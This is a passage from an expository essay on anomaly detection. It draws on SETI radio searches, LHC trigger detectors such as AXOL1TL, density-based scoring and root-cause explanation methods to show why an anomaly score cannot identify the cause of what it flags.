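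In May 2022, Ma and colleagues observed the five stars again with the same equipment. The software returned 72 events, and none resembled the original eight. They drew no firm conclusion about what the signals had been. A single repeat observation can't distinguish passing interference from a transmitter that has switched off, although interference is far more common.

During the inspection, the team also rejected any candidate whose drift rate differed between the three ON scans, because some orbit will fit any three drift rates and no one can check that orbit with a single telescope. This rule would have rejected a real signal from a transmitter whose acceleration changed noticeably over half an hour.

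### From 99 percent precision to one in thousands

Before the search, Ma and colleagues tested the classifier on 24,000 simulated snippets. It had a precision of 0.993, a recall of 0.985 and an AUC of 0.9993. In the real search, people inspected 20,515 cases, and eight remained as final candidates. Even if all eight were genuine, they would make up only about one in 2,600 of the cases inspected.

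Most of this gap comes from the base rate. Half of the test snippets contained a signal, so the published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.7 percent. At that rate, 115 million snippets with almost no signals among them would produce about 800,000 false alarms. Precision would be close to zero even if the classifier worked as well as it had in the test.

It actually flagged three to four times that many, so it also performed worse on real data. The training backgrounds came from only three cadences, and Ma and colleagues think the network may have learned the peculiarities of those cadences. They also suspect that inserting a signal changed the statistics of a snippet in ways the network learned to recognise. Their test could not have exposed that problem, because they inserted the test signals in the same way. The test was also easy because some of its backgrounds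 came from an interference-free part of the band.

The recall of 0.985 has similar limits, since it applies only to simulated signals that were fairly bright, drifted by no more than 8 hertz per second and lasted through all three ON scans. Fast-drifting signals were scarce in the training data, and some leave the frequency window before the cadence ends. The team estimate that their sensitivity falls from about 80 percent at a drift of 6 hertz per second to about 25 percent at 10 hertz per second.

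### A simpler method on the same archive

Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, recovered five of the eight candidates without any machine learning. They relied on kurtosis, a statistic that is about zero for values on a bell curve and rises when a few values lie far from the rest. For N brightness values x with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ, it is

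kurtosis = (1/N) × Σ(x − x̄)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

Pure receiver noise roughly follows a bell curve, so a spectrogram patch with no signal has a kurtosis near zero. A bright thin line raises the kurtosis. Painter and colleagues looked for patches with a high kurtosis in at least two of the three ON scans and a low one in every OFF scan.

They applied this to 6,630 cadences and began with 24,368,715 patches that showed some sign of a signal. The kurtosis test left 175,160, and filters for signals without drift and for short bursts of broadband noise left 14,168. The team inspected all 14,168 by eye and found 75 good candidates, then attributed all 75 to interference, mainly because they found near-copies in observations of other stars. For example, two stars both had a candidate at 1412.48393 megahertz, which is hard to explain if the signals came from two separate planetary systems.

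For the lowest of their four frequency bands, they also conclude from the null result that at most 0.38 percent of stars within 50 parsecs (about 160 light years) have a continuous narrowband transmitter above a certain power. This matches 3/798, the usual 95 percent limit when a search of 798 stars finds nothing. The calculation assumes that the search would have detected every such transmitter in the frequencies it covered. But the method rejects a real signal if interference falls in the same patch, and it lost two candidates from an earlier survey that way.

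### A hundred billion windows

Pardo and colleagues made fewer assumptions about a signal's shape. They took recordings of about 800 stars in each of three frequency bands and cut them into windows 220 hertz wide, which gave about 10¹¹ sets of spectrograms. For each set, they measured how closely the six scans resembled one another and reduced the results to a point on a two-dimensional map. They still used simulations to decide which points to keep, choosing those that fell where simulated ON-only signals had landed.

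About a million candidates remained. The team discarded the noisiest 5 percent of observations, which had supplied 65 percent of the candidates, and ranked the others by two scores. The frequency score favours quiet parts of the band, and the similarity score favours candidates whose ON scans resemble each other but not the OFF scans. People inspected about 20,000 cases. About 2,000 passed a quick look, but none passed a closer inspection.

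The first look also gave the team a way to test their scores.

| How the cases were chosen | Share that passed the first look |
|---|---|
| At random | under 3% |
| Highest frequency scores | about 7% |
| Highest similarity scores | about 14% |
| Highest on both scores combined | about 22% |

Each score helps select candidates for review that look promising at first glance, and the two work better together than either does alone. The percentages don't measure recall, because the data contain no known real signals. Passing the first look doesn't reliably indicate a real signal, since every candidate that passed turned out to be interference or instrument noise.

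If the random sample was typical of the million candidates, up to 30,000 of them would have passed a first look, but the reviewers saw only about 2,000 of those.

Ma's eight candidates offer another rough check, since three teams have now processed many of the same recordings.

| Candidate | Drift (hertz per second) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Painter and colleagues | Pardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
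| 1 | 1.11 | 7 | Missed, too weak | Failed first filter |
| 2 | −0.44 | 16 | Recovered | Failed first filter |
| 3 | −0.05 | 58 | Recovered | Ranked high, not reviewed |
| 4 | −0.11 | 30 | Missed, excluded frequency | Noisy observation, discarded |
| 5 | −0.11 | 45 | Missed, excluded frequency | Noisy observation, discarded |
| 6 | −0.18 | 40 | Recovered | Noisy observation, discarded |
| 7 | 0.10 | 129 | Recovered | Ranked high, not reviewed |
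| 8 | −0.13 | 34 | Recovered | Ranked high, not reviewed |

Pardo and colleagues find it reassuring that most of the candidates that passed their first filter ranked in the top few percent, meaning that the scores match the judgment of Ma's reviewers about what looks promising. But the top 3 percent of a million candidates on one score is 30,000 cases, more than the team reviewed in total, so a high rank on one score did not guarantee a review.

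The longer lists also differ. On average, more than 60 percent of the events that Ma's classifier flagged in a cadence were absent from the results of each of two earlier searches. Croft takes such differences as a reason to keep trying new methods on old data, but the methods may only be picking out different kinds of interference. Without a confirmed signal to test the methods on, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from real signals that a search missed.

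Astronomers have had more success in the same archive when searching for signals they could describe. Croft mentions a neural network trained to find pulses from a known source of fast radio bursts, which are brief, bright flashes from distant galaxies. The network found 72 pulses that earlier searches of the same data had missed.

### Removing whatever is common

*Anomaly Detection and Radio-frequency Interference Classification with Unsupervised Learning* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2024) describes GLOBULAR, a method for filtering detections made by the standard search software, turboSETI. It represents each detection, or "hit", by 13 numbers, such as its frequency, drift rate and bandwidth. A clustering algorithm then groups similar hits. Interference from one kind of satellite tends to form a dense group, so the method discards the groups and keeps the hits that belong to none.

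The team ran eight rounds of this clustering on observations of 97 nearby galaxies, which cut the number of hits by 93.1 percent, from 1,917,903 to 132,885. Only two events then passed the usual ON/OFF comparison, 99.3 percent fewer than the 288 that passed without clustering. One was a known false alarm, and the other seemed to be random flickering in the radio emission of hydrogen gas.

To measure how many signals GLOBULAR loses, the team planted 100 simulated ones. The standard software alone recovered 86, and adding GLOBULAR reduced that to 69. This is a loss of about one in five, though Jacobson-Bell and colleagues call the number only slightly lower. Single hits fell by less, from 296 to 264, or 11 percent. But a signal has to appear in all three ON scans to count as an event, so losing one hit loses the whole signal.

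The planted signals also favoured the method. All of them were extremely bright, and the team had seeded every batch with 100 similar simulated signals and kept any real hit that clustered with them. The 69 percent therefore applies to a kind of signal that the method was set up to keep. A signal of an unexpected shape would be kept only if it were unlike everything else, and the team left it to future work to measure how often that happens.

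Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the survey. One person can inspect 288 events in about a day, and I would not give up a fifth of the recoverable signals to avoid that work. In a survey a thousand times larger, the choice would be between reviewing 288,000 events and 2,000, and most teams could manage only the 2,000.

### Forty million collisions a second

Radio astronomers can search their archive again, but the experiments at the LHC can store only a tiny share of their data. Bunches of protons cross there 40 million times a second. According to the CMS Collaboration, custom electronics in the CMS detector select about 100,000 collisions a second, with 4 microseconds for each decision. A farm of processors then cuts these to a few thousand a second for storage, or roughly one in 10,000 of all collisions.

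Most of these triggers look for something physicists specified in advance, such as a very energetic muon. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two anomaly detectors that CMS added to the first stage to catch collisions nobody had specified. CMS trained both on collisions it had recorded without selecting them by content.

The first, AXOL1TL, is a VAE that works on particles the electronics have already identified. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) lists its inputs as ten jets, four electrons or photons, four muons and the missing transverse energy, an imbalance that can point to an invisible particle. The encoder reduces these to a code of eight numbers. To save time, the trigger leaves out the decoder and adds up the squares of the eight means:

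score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

This is the squared distance of the mean code from zero. In the thermometer example, that distance flagged the unusually hot day but missed the disagreement between the thermometers.

The second detector, CICADA, works earlier in the chain, on a grid of 252 energy deposits that resembles a very coarse image. Its full version, an autoencoder that uses reconstruction error, is too large for the trigger hardware, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's error directly from the image.

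These shortcuts make the detectors fast. *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024) reports that AXOL1TL takes 50 nanoseconds, about one eightieth of the time available for the whole first-stage decision.

A smaller copy of a network can also fail to reproduce the original's scores. In *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers*, Chung, Cleeve and colleagues (2025) adapted CICADA's design to images from a neutrino detector. The small network's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the full autoencoder's for large image segments, but only 0.42 for the smallest. These figures don't apply to CMS, which has different data, but they show why the copy needs testing as well as the original.

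### The recording rate as a review budget

CMS first tried AXOL1TL in 2023 on a copy of the trigger hardware that received live data but couldn't cause anything to be recorded. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) describes score thresholds that select 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 collisions a second. The lowest rate is one collision in 40,000, which puts the threshold at the 99.9975th percentile of scores.

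A permitted rate, like the 2,000 reviews in the earlier example, is fixed in advance and determines the threshold. If running conditions change and ordinary collisions score higher, the threshold must rise, and recall falls even though the unusual collisions have not changed.

Here the main limit is room in the data stream rather than human attention. A collision that another trigger has already selected takes up no extra room, so the anomaly detector adds only the collisions that it alone selects. Vami reports that in 2024 these made up less than 1 percent of the first-stage rate, which would be under about 1,000 a second.

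Precision can be far lower in a collider search than in a radio search. Suppose a new process produced one collision an hour and the trigger caught 30 percent of them. If the trigger recorded 1,000 collisions a second, there would be 12 million ordinary ones for each one of interest. That is too many for reviewers to look through, so physicists look for a bump, which is an excess of collisions at one mass. They don't have to decide what any single collision was, as long as the new process occurs often enough to stand out. Astronomers can't use this method on a radio signal that appears only once.

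### What the triggers have recorded

In 2024 the two CMS detectors selected more than four billion collisions for storage. Other triggers also selected many of these, so they would have been stored anyway. CMS checked the AXOL1TL data by plotting the combined mass of pairs of muons, and well-known particles such as the J/ψ and the Z boson stood out. The data were more strongly enriched in the Z boson, which is rarer and more energetic than the J/ψ.

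The plot shows that the recorded data are sound, and Vami takes it as evidence that the detector mainly selects events a physicist would find interesting. But conventional triggers are also good at catching a Z boson that decays to two energetic muons, so the plot is weak evidence that AXOL1TL catches events they miss. Searching the data for signatures that conventional triggers can't select was still the next step when Vami presented these results in the summer of 2026.

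The evidence on how well these detectors find unknown particles comes from simulations. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) compares the fourth version of AXOL1TL with the fifth, which CMS introduced in 2025. The new version replaces the distance from zero with squared reconstruction error, and adds a network that extracts features from the collision before the VAE processes it. At the same total rate, it selects a larger share of most types of simulated new particles. Because CMS made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

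These detectors may only measure how much activity a collision produces. Chung and colleagues found that scores for neutrino images rose with the number of particle tracks and with total brightness. If AXOL1TL measured only this, a simple trigger on the summed momentum of the jets should do as well. Giacalone reports that AXOL1TL's fifth version selects more of the simulated signals than such a trigger while recording fewer collisions overall. This is good evidence that it uses more than total momentum, at least for the signals in the comparison.

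ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, has been more cautious. Its anomaly detector, GELATO, has two stages. The first is a VAE trained alongside a second network that learned to tell reconstructions from real data, which pushes the VAE to make sharper reconstructions. Only the VAE's encoder runs in the trigger. A simpler autoencoder then examines the collisions that the first stage selects.

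According to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026), ATLAS began in spring 2025 by monitoring the first stage's rate for stability. Giacalone gives the current rates as 1 collision a second for the first stage and 0.1 for the second, with targets of 500 and 10. In ten hours, the second stage yields 3,600 collisions at its current rate and would yield 360,000 at its target rate. It is too early to expect results from the system.

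### Searching the stored collisions

CMS has completed an anomaly search on collisions it recorded from 2016 to 2018 with ordinary triggers. The team looked for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet with an unusual internal structure. Five methods each selected the most anomalous 1 percent of collisions, and the team then checked for a bump in the mass distribution of the selected collisions.

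One method used the reconstruction error of a VAE. The team let its threshold vary with mass, because a single threshold would have flagged many very heavy pairs of jets just for being rare and distorted the mass plot. Three other methods trained a classifier to distinguish two samples of collisions, one that might contain a signal and one that should contain almost none. If there is no signal, the samples are alike and the classifier cannot tell them apart. The fifth method used simulated signals as a loose guide to what an anomaly might look like.

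None of the methods found an excess above three standard deviations. The largest was 2.9 standard deviations, at a mass of 2.3 teraelectronvolts. A second method found an excess of 2.2 at the same mass, but this is hardly independent support, because the two methods are variants of one technique applied to the same data. These figures also don't account for the number of masses and methods the team tried, and with that many chances a fluctuation of this size isn't surprising.

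The CMS null result is more informative than those of the radio searches because CMS had better ways to test its methods. The team added simulated signals of different strengths to simulated data and repeated the whole analysis, including the training. For the two kinds of signal they compared, every method was more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than a search designed for that signal. In the most favourable case, anomaly detection reduced the amount of signal needed for a discovery by a factor of 6.4.

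Particle physicists also tested one of the classifier techniques on a real target, the top quark, which has been known since 1995. They applied it to a sample of lighter jets without giving it any information about the top quark, and it isolated a clear top-quark signal with a nominal significance above ten standard deviations. Technosignature searches have no comparable target to test on, apart from spacecraft such as Voyager. Still, the test used a fairly common particle and a classifier trained on stored data, so it doesn't establish what an autoencoder in the trigger would detect.

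### Misses that nobody can go back for

All of these offline tests depend on saved data. Painter and colleagues could check Ma's eight candidates because the recordings still existed, and anyone with a better method can search those recordings again. But MacMahon and Czech note that in most of the early surveys, Breakthrough Listen deleted the raw voltages after making spectrograms from them, so later searches can use only the detail the spectrograms preserve.

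A trigger leaves much less data to reanalyze. CMS keeps some collisions regardless of their content, and physicists can run a new anomaly detector on those to see what the old one would have rejected. But such a sample, like a random audit of unflagged radio data, would almost certainly miss a very rare process.

In simulations, the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, catches more of most kinds of new particle than the fourth did at the same trigger rate. A radio team would run an improved detector like this on its old recordings, but CMS can't run it on the 2024 collisions that no trigger selected, because it never stored them.

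## Why can the score not say what a flagged input is?

People can store a flagged collision or spectrogram and study it later to find out what caused the flag. The detector adds only a score to the recording, and there are four reasons the score can't identify the cause. Different causes can produce the same score. Finding the most probable cause takes information that a model of normal data doesn't contain. The ranking of inputs depends on how people chose to measure them. Finally, the evidence needed to identify the cause may lie outside the input.

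### One score, many causes

In the thermometer example, the score is (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so the readings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (7, 5) all score 1. We therefore can't tell from the score which thermometer read higher or how warm the room was.

A user can go back to the readings, but these can be ambiguous too. The reading (2, 0) could mean that sunlight has warmed the first thermometer by two degrees, or that the whole room is two degrees warmer than usual and the second thermometer has stuck at zero. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) describes the same problem with an unusual pressure reading in an industrial plant. A faulty sensor needs to be recalibrated or replaced, while a real change in pressure may require intervention in the process itself.

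A list of flagged inputs can include very different things. The one from the supernova search included active galactic nuclei and flaring white dwarfs. A score can still give some evidence of the cause. If receiver faults usually produce far larger errors than satellites do, a very high score is a reason to suspect a fault. But a team needs examples of each cause to learn which scores it tends to produce.

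### The missing probabilities

Bayes' rule shows what else they need. For a flagged input x and a possible cause C, it gives

P(C | x) = p(x | C) × P(C) / [sum of p(x | C′) × P(C′) over all possible causes C′]

Here P(C), the prior, is the share of flagged inputs that have cause C. The likelihood, p(x | C), is how often flagged inputs with that cause look like x.

Suppose two telescopes record the same strange spectrogram, and their detectors give it the same score. The first telescope has an old receiver that often fails. The second has a new receiver but sits under a busy satellite route. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity there are only three possible causes.

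| Cause | Likelihood | Prior, first telescope | Probability, first telescope | Prior, second telescope | Probability, second telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver fault | 10% | 60% | 88% | 5% | 20% |
| New satellite | 2% | 39.9% | 12% | 94.9% | 78% |
| Unknown distant transmitter | 50% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2% |

The cause is probably a receiver fault at the first telescope and a satellite at the second, even though the spectrogram and the likelihoods are identical. The distant transmitter fits the data best in both places, but it is improbable because its prior is so low. Nobody knows the true prior, but at the second telescope it would have to be almost 5 percent for the transmitter to be more likely than not.

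An anomaly detector trained on normal data supplies none of the numbers in this table. At best, it estimates p(x | normal), the probability of the input under ordinary conditions. A low value is a reason to doubt that the input is ordinary, but it doesn't help identify which of the three causes is responsible, because p(x | normal) doesn't appear in the comparison between them. If all three causes produce the same spread of scores, the score alone gives no reason to change one's beliefs about which cause is responsible.

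### The same balls, measured three ways

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a probability density can't measure how unusual an input is on its own, even if the model is perfect, because the density depends on the choice of coordinates.

For example, suppose a machine makes balls with diameters x between 0 and 1 centimetre, and the probability density of the diameters is 2x, so larger balls are more common. An inspector could record each ball's diameter, surface area or volume. Any one of these determines the other two, so all three records contain the same information.

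Changing from x to a new coordinate z = f(x) divides the density by the rate at which f changes:

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

If the inspector records volume as a fraction of the largest ball's volume, then z = x³ and f′(x) = 3x². The density becomes 2x/(3x²), or 2/(3x), which is higher for small balls. Only 4 percent of the balls are less than 2 millimetres wide, but they all fall in the lowest 0.8 percent of the volume scale.

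| What the inspector records | Density for a 1 mm ball | Density for a 9 mm ball | Ball with the lower density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 mm |
| Surface area | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 | 9 mm |

A detector that flags low densities would therefore rank the small ball as more anomalous if it received diameters, and the large ball as more anomalous if it received volumes. If it received surface areas, it couldn't rank one above the other.

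Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is possible for a very broad class of distributions. They construct a reversible change of coordinates that gives the points almost any densities they choose. With two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This defeats both a simple density threshold and the typicality test for single inputs. They suggest the argument as another possible reason why some models assign higher density to unfamiliar photographs than to familiar ones.

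In one of their examples, they generated an image in which nearly all the pixels were close to black. About one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a slightly lighter shade of black. A method based on the true density flags only the slightly lighter black pixels, although the white ones are the obvious anomalies to a person. This is because the white pixels' values fall within such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black pixels.

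One objection is that these coordinates are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. But ordinary choices can also change the ranking. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds a spectrogram pixel with a power of 110 as 100, and another with a power of 2 as 1. The squared errors are 100 and 1. Astronomers often express power in decibels, a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the squared errors are about 0.2 and 9. The faint pixel now has the larger error. (A network trained on decibels would also learn different reconstructions, which could change the ranking again.)

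The score incorporates someone's judgment about what counts as different, because the user chooses the representation to reflect the differences that matter. It seems right that a detector should depend on this choice, since a factory that sells balls by weight, for example, has good reason to record volume. Pardo and colleagues make a similar point about their radio search: "There are many ways to be abnormal, many ways to define similarity". When they arranged their spectrograms on a two-dimensional map, they got better results from a less common measure of distance than from the usual straight-line one, and they called this choice more critical than the other settings they had tried.

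Dividing the density of normal data by the density of anomalies gives a score that doesn't depend on coordinates, because a change of coordinates affects both densities in the same way. If the anomalous balls had evenly spread diameters, the ratio would be 0.2 for the small ball and 1.8 for the large one, whichever measurement the inspector recorded. But if they had evenly spread volumes, the ratios would be 6.7 and 0.74, and the ranking would reverse. The user has to guess how anomalies are distributed, which is again the likelihood missing from Bayes' rule. Using a plain density threshold also amounts to guessing, in this case that anomalies are spread evenly over whichever coordinates the user chose.

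### Evidence outside the input

Sometimes even a perfect model of every cause could not identify what produced a flagged input, because the input lacks the evidence needed to tell the causes apart. For example, Imran's classifier was not given the OFF scans, which could have shown that the thin, steeply slanting lines it often accepted were simulated interference.

At the brightness where the problem was worst, the detector flagged 62.7 percent of these lines, compared with 55.25 percent of the signals in the validation data. Imran doesn't conclude that the detector flags interference more often than real signals, because 62.7 percent was the highest of five rates and the difference could be due to chance. At the same brightness, the detector flagged 41 percent of slightly steeper lines that, like a real signal, appeared only in the ON scans.

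Imran then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's score. He compared 12 false alarms caused by the slanting interference with 12 true detections of curved lines that had similar scores. The highlighted areas followed the line in both groups. To check that these areas mattered, he erased the six highest-ranked regions of each image. This removed 85 percent of the rise in score that the line had caused in the false alarms and 68 percent in the true detections, while erasing random regions removed almost none. The test he had planned, which erased only three regions, didn't meet its criterion. The maps seem to show correctly which part of the image raised the score, but that part looks the same whether the line comes from a star or from a local transmitter.

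This was a supervised network rather than an anomaly detector. A single author trained it once and tested it on simulated signals, and another training run could give quite different rates. Whatever the rates, any detector that receives only the ON scans must give the same score to two recordings that differ only in the OFF scans.

Imran tried to supply the missing evidence with a filter that compared the average ON and OFF scans after the classifier had flagged something. The filter reduced false alarms caused by the slanting interference from 62.7 to 0.7 percent, but it kept only 25 of 1,775 genuine detections across all the shapes and brightnesses he tested. It averaged each frequency over time before comparing the scans, which spread a slanting line thinly over many frequencies. A comparison along the path of the line might work much better, but he didn't test one.

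Searches that compare the ON and OFF scans more successfully still need evidence from elsewhere, such as the near-copies that Painter and colleagues found or the repeat observation by Ma and colleagues. Ma's software could not have used the repeat observation, which had not been made yet.

Security analysts also rely on information outside the alert, such as what else a machine has been doing. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a system that learns which information analysts consult and suggests it for new alerts. In a user study, the suggestions raised participants' accuracy in classifying alerts by 21.1 percent and cut the time they took by 24 percent. The participants were not security analysts, so professionals might benefit less, but the result supports the idea that an alert often lacks the information needed to judge it.

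### The semantic gap

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson named this problem the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions. An anomaly detector flags traffic that differs from the usual traffic, but a network operator needs to know what the difference means. The traffic could come from an attack, a broken device or a newly installed program. Its meaning also depends on local rules. File-sharing traffic, for example, is harmless in an organisation that allows it but a violation in one that forbids it.

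Security researchers still describe explaining what a detector has flagged as an open problem. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses detectors that record how the programs, files and network connections on a computer interact. Published tests report nearly perfect accuracy, but an industrial survey cited in the paper found that the effort of interpreting the output was a key obstacle to using these detectors. One of the better systems reduces the items an analyst has to inspect from thousands to between 41 and 123, but the analyst still has to work out whether those items together form an attack and in what order it happened.

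Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, also call the alerts of deep anomaly detectors difficult to interpret and audit. They add that an operator needs to know the reason for an alert before acting on it, because the action may be to block a customer. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) says that an analyst may face hundreds or thousands of alerts, and that explaining why an alert is likely correct would be "of extreme value". *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists the closed-world assumption, which Sommer and Paxson criticized, among the structural weaknesses of anomaly-based detection.

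Zheng and Fu each have a reason to describe the problem as serious, because each presents a new system meant to solve it. The tools security teams use are better evidence of how serious it is. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that these teams still depend heavily on rules, and describes interpretability as essential for them. Someone who writes a rule to catch a particular kind of attack already knows what a match is supposed to mean. The same paper describes another obstacle to learned detectors: evaluations that ignore the constraints of real deployments.

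### What explanation methods can locate

Researchers have developed many ways to explain an anomaly score. The simplest is a residual map, which shows the error for each pixel or sensor instead of one average for the whole input. For Suzuki's carbon star, most of the error on the map would be in the carbon bands, which an astronomer would recognise.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, say that most deep detectors offer little insight into why a sample is anomalous. Their detector computes its score from differences, one for each input feature, so a user can see how much each feature contributed.

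However, the feature with the largest error isn't always the faulty one. Suppose three sensors normally give readings of the form (3t, t, t), so the first reads three times as high as each of the other two. All three should now read zero, but the first has broken and reads 11. A linear autoencoder would return the normal reading nearest to (11, 0, 0), which is (9, 3, 3). The broken sensor then has an error of 2, while each working sensor has an error of 3.

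*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes this effect, which engineers call smearing. A better method calculates, for each sensor, how far the total error would fall if only that sensor's reading could change. In the example, changing the first reading from 11 to 0 removes the error entirely. Changing only the second or only the third reading lowers the total squared error from 22 to 12.1 at best. For principal component analysis, this method always gives the faulty sensor a contribution at least as large as any other's if only one sensor is faulty.

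ARCANA applies a similar idea to autoencoders. It searches for a small correction x_bias that would make the input easy to rebuild, while changing as few features as possible. If x_corr = x + x_bias is the corrected input and AE(x_corr) is its reconstruction, ARCANA minimises

(1 − α) × ½‖x_corr − AE(x_corr)‖² + α × ‖x_corr − x‖₁

The first term is small if the network can rebuild the corrected input well. The second adds up the sizes of the changes, which favours corrections to only a few features. α sets the balance between them. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also explains a flag by finding a similar input that the detector would have accepted.

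*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) compares ARCANA's results with faults that technicians had identified in the substations, which transfer heat from a city's hot-water network to individual buildings. The study describes three cases.

| Problem | What ARCANA ranked highest | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| No hot water | The hot-water temperature setting, which had dropped to 10 °C | Someone had set the controller to night mode |
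| Too little heat | Water flow on the network side, which was near zero | A faulty pressure regulator |
| No heat | Temperature at the top of the storage tank | A faulty charging pump |

In the first case, the ranking pointed almost directly to the cause. In the third, the tank's temperature received 55 percent of the total weight, but the low temperature was a symptom. A valve setting came second with 15 percent, probably because the controller was compensating for heat that the pump wasn't delivering. An engineer who knew how the parts were connected could have traced these clues back to the pump.

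The study reports that the highlighted features were consistent with the technicians' findings and supported diagnosis, which seems fair. But these were three selected examples, so they don't show how often ARCANA would lead an engineer to the right cause.

Larger tests usually measure an easier task than finding the cause. For example, *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested how well several methods located the anomalous part of a sound, using the F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A standard autoencoder scored at most 0.55, using its error map. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, reached 0.63 with a saliency map, a map of how sensitive the network's output is to each part of the input.

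The same study also tested whether the explanations matched the network's behaviour, by replacing the highlighted regions with the network's reconstruction and measuring how far the error fell. The masked autoencoder's error map did best on this test, although its saliency map had been better at locating the anomaly. An explanation can therefore describe the score accurately without being the best guide to where the anomaly is. Neither test covered what produced the sound.

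*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) comes a little closer to identifying what a flagged image means by sorting anomalies into logical ones, such as the wrong number of parts, and structural ones, which involve local damage. It assigned the correct type to 73.8 percent of anomalies on average, but guessing would be right about half the time if the two types were equally common. Even the correct type describes only the form of a defect, not its cause. A missing screw could be due to a worker or an empty feeder.

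A separate explanation may also fail to match the detector. Fu and colleagues report that even methods designed for security, which summarise a trained detector as readable rules, disagreed with the detector on up to 7.17 percent of network connections. Their own system avoids this mismatch by learning the rules directly. Each rule describes normal traffic to a particular server as a set of ranges, for example a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes. The system flags any connection that fits none of the rules and shows the operator which conditions of the nearest rule the connection violated.

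The explanation then matches the detector exactly, but the operator learns only that the packets were, say, longer than usual. An attacker could have sent them, or the website could have added a page with large images. The violated ranges don't show which happened. Fu and colleagues allow for this by having operators confirm which flags were false alarms and updating the rules when there are too many.

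Another approach is to find the flagged input's nearest neighbours in latent space, the space of codes, and see what they have in common. This helps if the code preserves what made the input unusual, but it may not. In the thermometer example, the reading (2, 0) has the same code, 1, as the ordinary reading (1, 1), so its neighbours would all be ordinary days when the room was about one degree warmer than usual. And if the neighbours are themselves unexplained, finding them shows only that similar inputs have occurred before.

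### Naming known causes

Flagged inputs can still be diagnosed if records of past cases supply the priors and likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs and the detector lacks. If technicians have recorded the cause of each earlier fault, we can estimate a cause's prior from its share of those faults, and its likelihood from the pattern of readings that went with it.

*Anomaly Detection and Interpretation using Multimodal Autoencoder and Sparse Optimization* (2018) proposes a simple version of this for communication networks. The method computes how much each measurement contributed to an anomaly and groups anomalies with similar contributions. Once an operator has identified the cause of one anomaly, the software can label later ones in the same group. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses a look-up table to match the affected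 sensors to the affected part of a cooling system. In both cases, the meaning comes from a person who identified the fault or knew the equipment.

Software that must choose from a list of known causes will assign a new kind of fault to one of the old causes, the same weakness as in the classifier for cats and dogs. A team can let it answer "none of these", but then someone has to investigate.

A causal model needs fewer examples of past faults. It describes which variables influence which others, and how they behave under normal conditions. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) explains the usual procedure. Researchers fit an equation for each variable to normal data, using the variables that directly influence it. For a new observation, they calculate how far each variable departs from its equation, then divide the responsibility for an unusual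 outcome among these departures. If a pump slows down and a tank cools as a result, only the pump departs from its equation, because the tank's temperature is normal for such a slow pump. This procedure would correct the district heating example if the model included a measurement of the pump.

Suhr and colleagues use a causal model to distinguish faulty measurements from real changes. Suppose the temperature in a boiler determines its pressure, and the pressure determines the flow of steam. The pressure gauge then reads far too low for the temperature. If the steam flow is as low as one would expect at that pressure, the pressure has probably fallen. If the flow is normal for the temperature, the gauge is probably wrong, because a real drop in pressure would require a second failure that happened to bring the flow back to normal. The method assigns each failure a low prior probability, so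 it calculates that one failure is more likely than two.

This method works only if another variable that depends on the measured one can confirm the reading. Nothing in the model depends on the steam flow, so if the flow reading alone is strange, the method can't distinguish a faulty meter from a real change. Suhr and colleagues show that under their assumptions the two possibilities predict exactly the same data. The method also needs a correct diagram of what influences what, with no hidden cause affecting several variables. Even a perfect classifier would make some errors, such as mistaking a rare but natural fluctuation for a change in the process.

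Unlike a list of known faults, a causal model can detect a kind of change that nobody has seen before. For example, it would show that something had lowered a boiler's pressure, but it couldn't identify a leak as the reason if it had no variable for leaks.

The ON/OFF cadence depends on a similar small causal model, in which the telescope's direction determines whether a signal from the target reaches the receiver. That model can't identify the source of a signal either, because interference may happen to switch on and off at the right times.

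## What do human reviewers add, and how reliable are they?

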